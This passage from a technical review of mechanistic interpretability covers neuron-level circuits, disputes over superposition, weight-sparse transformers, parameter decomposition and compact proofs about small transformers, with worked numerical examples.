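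After the freezing, the neuron still multiplies g · x by u · x, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the activation twice, once through g · x and once through u · x. For example, if g · x is 2, u · x is 3 and the frozen factor is 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28, but the input times the gradient is 10.56. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, so that the contributions add up to the activation.

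With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment. Its advantage is smaller when the units are whole heads and MLPs. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, its average CMD for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.08, the same as for ordinary attribution patching.

The circuits were much less sparse in their connections than in their neurons. Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to 500,000 connections on one example, and needed about 100,000 of those connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A person can read through a list of 200 neurons but not a graph with 100,000 connections. The result is therefore better evidence that neurons can be used to locate a behaviour than that the algorithm can be read from the resulting graph.

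### Dallas and Austin without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. The agreement is striking because the two studies used different models, and one grouped neurons while the other grouped transcoder features.

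Individual neurons fit their groups less closely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also picked the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups they were looking for, and those 23 are only 9% of the neurons that passed the threshold.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, they could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron, described as the word "is" when referring to state capitals.

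These results are evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. But "Texas" is an easy wrong answer to a question about the state containing Dallas. The swap from Texas to California in Haiku was a harder test, because nothing in the prompt suggests "Sacramento".

### Did researchers misread the classic evidence?

Arora and colleagues leave open how much superposition there is, but Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for it was a mistake. Cammarata calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis. The essay comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and would profit if models turned out to be readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in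 Cammarata's work.

The original example of superposition, also from *Zoom In*, was a circuit in InceptionV1. A neuron for cars connected to a set of neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could read it back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

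This test is stricter than the usual definition of superposition, which requires only that some decoder could recover the features. It is the right test for a circuit, though, because a combination that no later component reads plays no part in the computation. The finding removes one famous example but does not affect the toy models, whose output layer reads overlapping features.

Cammarata's second argument concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In small networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks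 had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata found that neurons in the smallest versions represent coarser concepts. If networks shared neurons between unrelated features when they ran short of space, these neurons should instead have been the most arbitrary mixtures. This is evidence against superposition at the level of neurons in this family of networks, provided that other people would judge the same neurons legible. It does not transfer directly to language models, which have to represent far more rare and specific facts than an image classifier. *The Missing Curve Detectors* found that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons in the original InceptionV1 into features with clearer meanings. That result is consistent with both superposition and coarse concepts, since an autoencoder can also split a neuron for cars in general into features for several kinds of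 car.

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* to explain why neurons still appear to have several meanings. A neuron starts with one job and takes on related jobs during training, which lead to further ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history connects the meanings.

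People can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts if they try hard enough, so a plausible story connecting a trained neuron's meanings is weak evidence. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did, gives stronger evidence. It would be better still to mix the real pairs of meanings with random pairs and test whether blinded judges can tell which ones share a neuron.

Even if the account is correct, ablating the "iy" neuron to study spelling would also affect how the model handles "do it yourself", though the connection between the two makes this side effect easier to predict.

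### How many neurons have one job?

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative because u · x can be, and Cammarata calls each sign a *pole*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each pole's jobs separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

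These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for related topics such as other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. An auditor who examined only the strongest activations would count one job, while a stricter one could count several. The auditing tool also made mistakes. It looked only at earlier text, so it reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata says the overall number should be only a rough guide, and included it partly because early readers felt lost without one.

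The earlier project measured how well a short description accounts for a neuron's activity, while the audit checked whether the activations that an auditor chose to examine have a common theme. The two figures, 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026, therefore don't show that the interpretable share of neurons rose.

### Goodfire's test of a larger model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study that Goodfire published on 10 November, used more definite measures. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

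For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and ablated the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into *modes*. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Because the method defines a mode by what the neuron does in the network, texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

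AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

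The last result is impressive because it required a prediction about new text. The test behind the 95% figure was less demanding. A description such as "Colorado" easily separates passages about Colorado from random ones, but may not separate them from passages about Utah. Accuracy is also less informative when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. They would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

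### A small share of a very large number

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the share of neurons, this study fixed the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in all four families of *dense* models, which have no separate experts.

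| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's 7.8% also left out the shared expert, which the researchers had not ablated. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. A better selection rule, which ranks all the active neurons together, lowers the share needed to 12%.

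The router may also be part of the reason expert neurons look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, these neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

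These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, which only have to preserve a preference between two verb forms when the other neurons are set to their average values. The sparsity test sets neurons to zero, and the remaining neurons have to preserve all of the model's predictions. So a narrow behaviour may have a small circuit, but a complete account of how a large model processes one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

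The neurons outside the count could also matter on particular inputs. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions work best there. The 2.9% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the damage is concentrated on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2 nats, 2.9% is 0.058 nats per token. The damage could be 0.058 nats on every token, or it could be 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred, which would make the correct word about 330 times less likely there. Reporting the distribution of losses across tokens would distinguish the two cases.

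### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap worked on the question independently of Goodfire, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and published their study on 23 November 2026. They examined the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work interpreted a neuron by the texts that activate it.

They translated that vector into words with the *J-lens*, which averages gradients over many token positions to estimate how a change at an intermediate layer would affect the model's output. It produces one linear map for each layer, so it is easy to apply to any neuron. However, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average.

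One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires on prompts about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

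This result addresses only part of the objection to polysemantic neurons. Ablating the "John" neuron weakens both facts, so the neuron still belongs to two circuits. The neuron alone also doesn't give later components enough information to determine which John the text is about. The J-lens describes contributions through output words, so it may miss a second role with no obvious corresponding word.

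They next moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds generally, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without learning a new translation for each layer. The finding also makes it less likely that a neuron's label is valid only near the layer where someone measured it.

The third objection was that facts involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Olah called this kind of distributed representation composition, as when separate neurons represent "green" and "square". Finding many neurons involved in one fact is therefore poor evidence of superposition. The extra neurons still make the circuit larger, and a researcher who ablates only the most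 obvious ones may wrongly conclude that the model stores the fact elsewhere.

### Neurons on unfamiliar text

All of these descriptions depend on the texts that researchers used to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists harder cases in response to Goodfire's work: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. To test a pattern that the model cannot have memorised, an experimenter could invent a random process, show the model a list of observations from it and ask for the next one. The post also suggests that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

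The objection matters most for audits, where researchers look for behaviours that ordinary text does not reveal. Transcoders have the same weakness, as the error nodes on scrambled text showed, but researchers can at least measure how much a transcoder failed to reconstruct. A neuron's activation is exact even when its description is wrong, so the graph does not show the mistake.

There is also little evidence yet about complicated behaviour. Early work on InceptionV1 explained many individual neurons but stalled in the later layers. Arora and colleagues have traced circuits for grammatical agreement, state capitals, addition, antonyms in several languages and the model's assumptions about its user. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group them. Such grouping would bring back some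 of the subjective choices researchers make when grouping learned features.

### From a readable neuron to an identified circuit

A neuron can have a clear meaning without having a unique role in a circuit. Both neurons in the small XOR example responded to simple properties of the input, yet each could count as computing "not both" or "neither". A graph made of readable neurons can be ambiguous in the same way, and the methods that rank neurons do not check whether a different set would work equally well. Readable neurons can still provide useful leads. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

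*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem from neuroscience called reverse inference. A brain region may become active when people feel fear, but its activity does not establish that someone is afraid, because the region also has other functions. The same caution applies to the two "Texas" neurons in Llama. Suppressing them on the Dallas question gives evidence about their role in answering it. If they fire on another prompt, a researcher must check what else activates them and what later neurons do with their output before inferring that the model is representing Texas.

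## Can weights be trained or decomposed into separate circuits?

Even a neuron with a clear meaning can belong to many circuits, because it connects to so much of the network. If the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a simple MLP neuron has 2,048 weights for reading from it and 2,048 for writing to it, and in an ordinary transformer almost none of them are zero. Some researchers have therefore trained new models in which most of these weights are zero. Others split an ordinary model's weights into simpler parts, hoping that only a few matter on any one input.

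### Training with very few connections

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at several points in each layer.

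To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. They are single neurons, single channels inside a head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

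where λ sets the price of a node. Every node outside the circuit stays at its average activation over the training data. The algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. It also rescales the circuit's final logits, a step that Gao and colleagues are not sure is principled.

These circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from ordinary models that predict code equally well. Part of the difference is automatic, since an ordinary model has a nonzero weight between almost any two nodes that could be connected. The researchers also tested whether each circuit was necessary by ablating only its nodes, which severely damaged performance on the task. This test adds support because a circuit can be sufficient for a task without being what the model normally uses.

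Using averages over all the training data has an advantage over patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. But using averages is still an easier test than causal scrubbing, which the circuits do not fully pass.

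### A complete circuit for closing a quotation mark

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant.
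3. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The mark then receives e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 20), or about 88%, of the attention. If the type signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.88 or −0.88.

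The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these edges. A researcher can therefore inspect the other 32 to see what else these components might do, which is much harder in an ordinary model, where a single neuron has thousands of connections. Some of the components also respond to things other than quotation marks elsewhere in the training data.

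### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a Python list. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2 and exceed it, but two among 40 would average only 0.05.

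Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model, not just the circuit, makes this mistake on long nested lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by adding a comment with unmatched open brackets before a flat list. These successful predictions are better evidence for the algorithm than finding a small circuit that preserves the right answers. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count in a similar way, although a different algorithm could fail in the same way.

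The diagram of this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but it leaves out a near-copy of the counting step in the next attention layer. The researchers removed the copy and strengthened the original to compensate. They checked that the two signals were closely related, and they warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition. Their small circuit is a reasonable summary of the algorithm, but the model uses both the original and the copy, so a behaviour can have more than one defensible circuit even with very few weights.

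The circuit for variable types is only partly understood. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position. Induction heads rely on the same arrangement. The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

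### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. Making a model sparser also worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so nobody is likely to deploy a sparse frontier model.

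They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, learned maps that translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention layer and each MLP. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the ordinary model's outputs and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers, so two such models could be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but training covers only the hybrids that switch models once.

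In the sparse model, the researchers found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They calculated how this channel would change if a double mark became a single one, used the bridge to translate this change, and added the result to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, with a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

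These experiments show that a direction found in the sparse model can control the ordinary one, but not that the ordinary model uses the same detector, key and value to close a string. The objection that Makelov and colleagues raised to patched directions therefore applies here too. A more convincing test would be to predict from the sparse circuit which parts of the ordinary model are necessary, and then ablate those parts.

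### Readable operations do not localise concepts

A model can also keep most of its weights while performing simpler operations with them. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a 125-million-parameter model in which each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

"A and B" = A × B

"A but not B" = A × (1 − B)

The values in the attention heads take the same form. The model performed about as well as a conventional one of the same size, so this approach avoids the large loss in performance that sparsity causes, at least at this scale.

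To make the detectors decisive, Oskin penalised v(1 − v), which is zero when a detector's value v is 0 or 1. The average penalty is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. A detector that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has no penalty, but neither does one that is always 0. With this penalty alone, most detectors got stuck, and only 2% of those in the feed-forward layers were both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin then required a minimum variance and let each unit mix in some of a conventional activation function, which raised the figure to 78%.

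Even so, Oskin concludes that being able to read a unit's operation does not show where a concept is located. Removing any one "A and B" unit barely changed the loss, while removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. To test whether the units were copies of each other or made different contributions, Oskin removed all of the "A and B" units in one layer and approximated their joint output with a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the lost performance, so the layer contained many copies of a few operations. Near the end of the network, recovery took about 256 directions.

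Simple properties of the text often had their own unit, and one unit detected line breaks perfectly. Abstract properties did not have their own units, and the clearest example was a signal for the boundaries between clauses and sentences. It was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

Oskin also tried penalising correlations between detectors. The penalty reduced the average number of later units that read a given concept from 21 to 1.4, and edits to single units had fewer side effects. But the number of inputs needed to describe a typical unit rose from 2 to 15, which made units more complicated to explain. All of these results come from single training runs.

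### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

*Parameter decomposition* leaves the trained model as it is and writes its weights as a sum of parts. The toy model with three features in a plane shows why this might work despite superposition. The matrix that stores the features is

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ

where eᵢ selects feature i and wᵢ is the direction that represents it. If only feature 1 is active, the other two terms are multiplied by zero, so removing them from W has no effect on what it stores. The three terms are separate even though the three directions overlap.

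*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most and keeps a preset number of them. The method required a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network. The results were also very sensitive to the preset number, and nobody would know the right number in advance for a real model.

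Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

so each part, or *subcomponent*, reads one direction (v_c) and writes one direction (u_c). There can be more subcomponents than dimensions. A small network predicts the importance g_c of each subcomponent on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

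m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Leaving out an extra term that replaces one layer at a time, the quantity to minimise is

error in the weights + β₁ × change in the model's output + β₃ × Σ |g_c|^p

where β₁, β₃ and p are constants. The last term encourages the method to call as many subcomponents as possible unimportant, and the random multipliers check whether they really are. They also discourage the splitting seen in sparse autoencoders, where several narrow features replace one broad feature. If the method split a subcomponent into narrow versions and marked only one as important, the others would return at random strengths and spoil the output.

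In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method used only five of its 20 available subcomponents, and each matched the direction of one feature almost exactly. When the model also included a two-dimensional identity matrix, which passes activations on unchanged, the method described that matrix with two subcomponents rather than one for each feature. It also found computations spread over two or three layers, whereas attribution-based decomposition struggled with more than two layers.

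These successes are informative only to the extent that researchers know what the test networks compute. Bhagat and colleagues questioned whether one of these networks, the 50-neuron model, computes in superposition as it appears to. The decomposition closely matched that network's weights, but this does not establish that the network computes a hundred separate functions.

### Decomposing a language model

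*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. In addition to random multipliers, they used an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose full or partial removal does the most damage. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents overall, but an average of only 205 at each token position.

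Using the adversary greatly changes the size of the circuit found. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, once without an adversary and once with one. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set under three tests.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Set of 6, found without an adversary | Set of 150, found with an adversary |
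|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Multiplied by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Multiplied by amounts the adversary chooses | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The set of six is easy to understand. Four subcomponents carry to the next position the information that "princess" is female, and the other two recognise the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they do not explain how the model suppresses other words that the remaining subcomponents would promote. Most circuit studies ablate everything outside the circuit in a single way, so their circuits could be missing parts for the same reason. The larger set of 150 subcomponents gives a more complete account, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of them.

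Their adversary can also create combinations that the intact model would never produce, and they argue that a good decomposition need not survive all of them. Theirs does not, since the KL divergence between the original and adversarial outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 25 after 160. A decomposition that passes random tests can therefore still fail badly in the worst case, which a formal proof would have to cover.

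The decomposition also loses some accuracy without an adversary. With random multipliers, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When the researchers scaled each subcomponent by its importance, the loss rose to 2.99, which the original had reached after 9% of its training.

Still, the subcomponents revealed structure that an analysis of whole heads would miss. In layer 1, a single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced this attention in all of them. Several heads therefore share the behaviour, although one head in the layer looks like a standard previous-token head.

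The researchers also edited the model through a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They changed what it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. This worked, but LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The edit is good evidence that they roughly understood what the subcomponent does, but not that decomposition is the best way to change a model.

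Parameter decomposition has an important advantage over sparse training because its parts come from the model under study, so it needs no bridge. However, this model is tiny compared with those people use, and even here explaining one pronoun involves 150 parts.

### Is the decomposition unique?

Subcomponents are not always unique. The two-dimensional identity matrix, for example, is equal to

e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

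but also to uuᵀ + vvᵀ for *any* two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1. Nothing in the matrix favours one pair over another. This ambiguity is harmless if researchers group the two subcomponents into one component, since they are always needed together. In toy models the right groups are obvious, but in a language model another algorithm has to choose them.

Two separate mechanisms can also merge into one subcomponent. If both write the same direction u but read different directions, v₁ and v₂, then

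uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which still reads one direction and writes one direction. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs. They added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages the method to separate such jobs, but they are not confident that it is the best choice.

Different objectives can produce different decompositions of the same network. In the 50-neuron network, attribution-based decomposition split the output weights into 100 components, roughly one per input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition found 50 subcomponents that were always needed together, which its developers interpret as a single component. They attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen preset number. But when they made the penalty on importance too strong, their method also produced approximately one subcomponent per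 input. They could reject that version because it reproduced the network's outputs less accurately. The choice would be harder in a language model, where every version has some error.

The results also depend on the random starting point in some cases. The decomposition of five features in two dimensions was stable across starting points, but the results for computations spread over several layers were not. In the language model, the method used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents even as the number available increased eightfold, whereas transcoders kept using more features as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that the method does not keep splitting parts whenever more subcomponents are available, but weaker evidence that the decomposition is unique, because two decompositions can have the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently.

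## What has been proved about circuits?

An adversarial search can find failures that random tests miss, but failures may still exist even if it finds none. Only a proof can rule them out, and only for a stated set of cases. Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee so far.

| What the proof shows | Over which set | For which models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is at least a certain value | All sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 | One-layer transformers without MLPs |
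| An MLP's output is close to that of a formula | All pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 | One-layer transformers trained on modular addition |
| Accuracy is at least a certain value | All pairs of rearrangements of five objects | Networks with one hidden layer |
| A circuit's output is close to the whole network's | All inputs near given images, or a range of ablation values | Small image classifiers |
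| A component stays in or out of the circuit | All datasets one edit away from the original | Larger image classifiers |
| A circuit picks the right closing quotation mark | 1,280 prompts, with small changes to the final residual stream | A modified model the size of GPT-2 small |

None of these results covers an unmodified language model. The first three are guarantees about whole networks or layers, and the explanation of the mechanism shortens the proof.

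### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The models average 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

The researchers first worked out how the models do this. A number's attention score is about 1.24 higher than that of the number one below it, so it gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention. In the sequence 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 therefore gets 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the head's attention. The head also copies numbers to the output by raising each one's logit in proportion to the attention it receives, so the largest number usually has the highest logit.

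Every theorem in the study has the form

accuracy ≥ b

and every proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of *any* model of this type, never gives a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the calculation on one particular model, which produces b. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. Because the argument holds for any model, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It can only make b lower than necessary.

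The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the cases by 64.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 50, 10, 40, 20. If we ignore order, the right answer's lead over any wrong answer lies between its leads on two simpler sequences, 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 40, 40, 20. If the model is right on both, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for order by assuming the worst case. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

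To speed up the check further, the researchers had to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They bounded parts of the computation separately and assumed that those parts combine in the worst possible way. They call this *pessimal ablation*, which replaces each unexplained activation with its worst-case value.

Bounding each part separately can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose a lead is the sum of two parts. In one case, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. In another, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The lead is at least 9 in both cases, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1. The researchers fix this by moving the second part's average in each case, 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both cases and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

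| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, after moving averages | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Averages moved, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The direct path runs from the last number's embedding to the logits without going through the head. The study's 102 strategies were brute force, the three-number proof and 100 faster variants.

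Sampling measures accuracy better than these proofs do. Testing a model on 10,000 random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The proofs are more useful for testing the explanation. The attention scores nearly follow a pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters, and proofs that rely on this pattern gave tighter bounds for models that follow it more closely. The proofs also showed that the researchers had not fully explained how the head's weights copy. They knew that the head copies, but they could not bound the copying without the extra computation of multiplying out its matrices.

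### How small errors compound

The pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, so ignoring everything else causes little error. The scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could bound the leftover error tightly when they multiplied the matrices first and then simplified the result. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation, but the four leftover errors then combine into a bound so far above the actual error that the guarantee is worthless.

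A rough calculation shows why. The models use 32 dimensions, so each entry in a product of four such matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. Suppose every entry in the four leftovers is either ε or −ε, so each term has size ε⁴. If the signs are random, most terms cancel and the sum is typically about √32,768 ε⁴, or 181ε⁴. If we know only the entries' sizes, we must allow for every term having the same sign, which gives a bound of 32,768ε⁴. This is about 181 times the typical size after three multiplications, and a deeper network would involve many more.

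Multiplying the leftovers together would show how much cancels, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Interference between features in superposition would add errors of this kind, but these models are far too small to show how much.

### Modular addition

Gross and colleagues' models had no MLPs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs as waves of a few frequencies, but had not explained how the MLP turns the inputs into the outputs.

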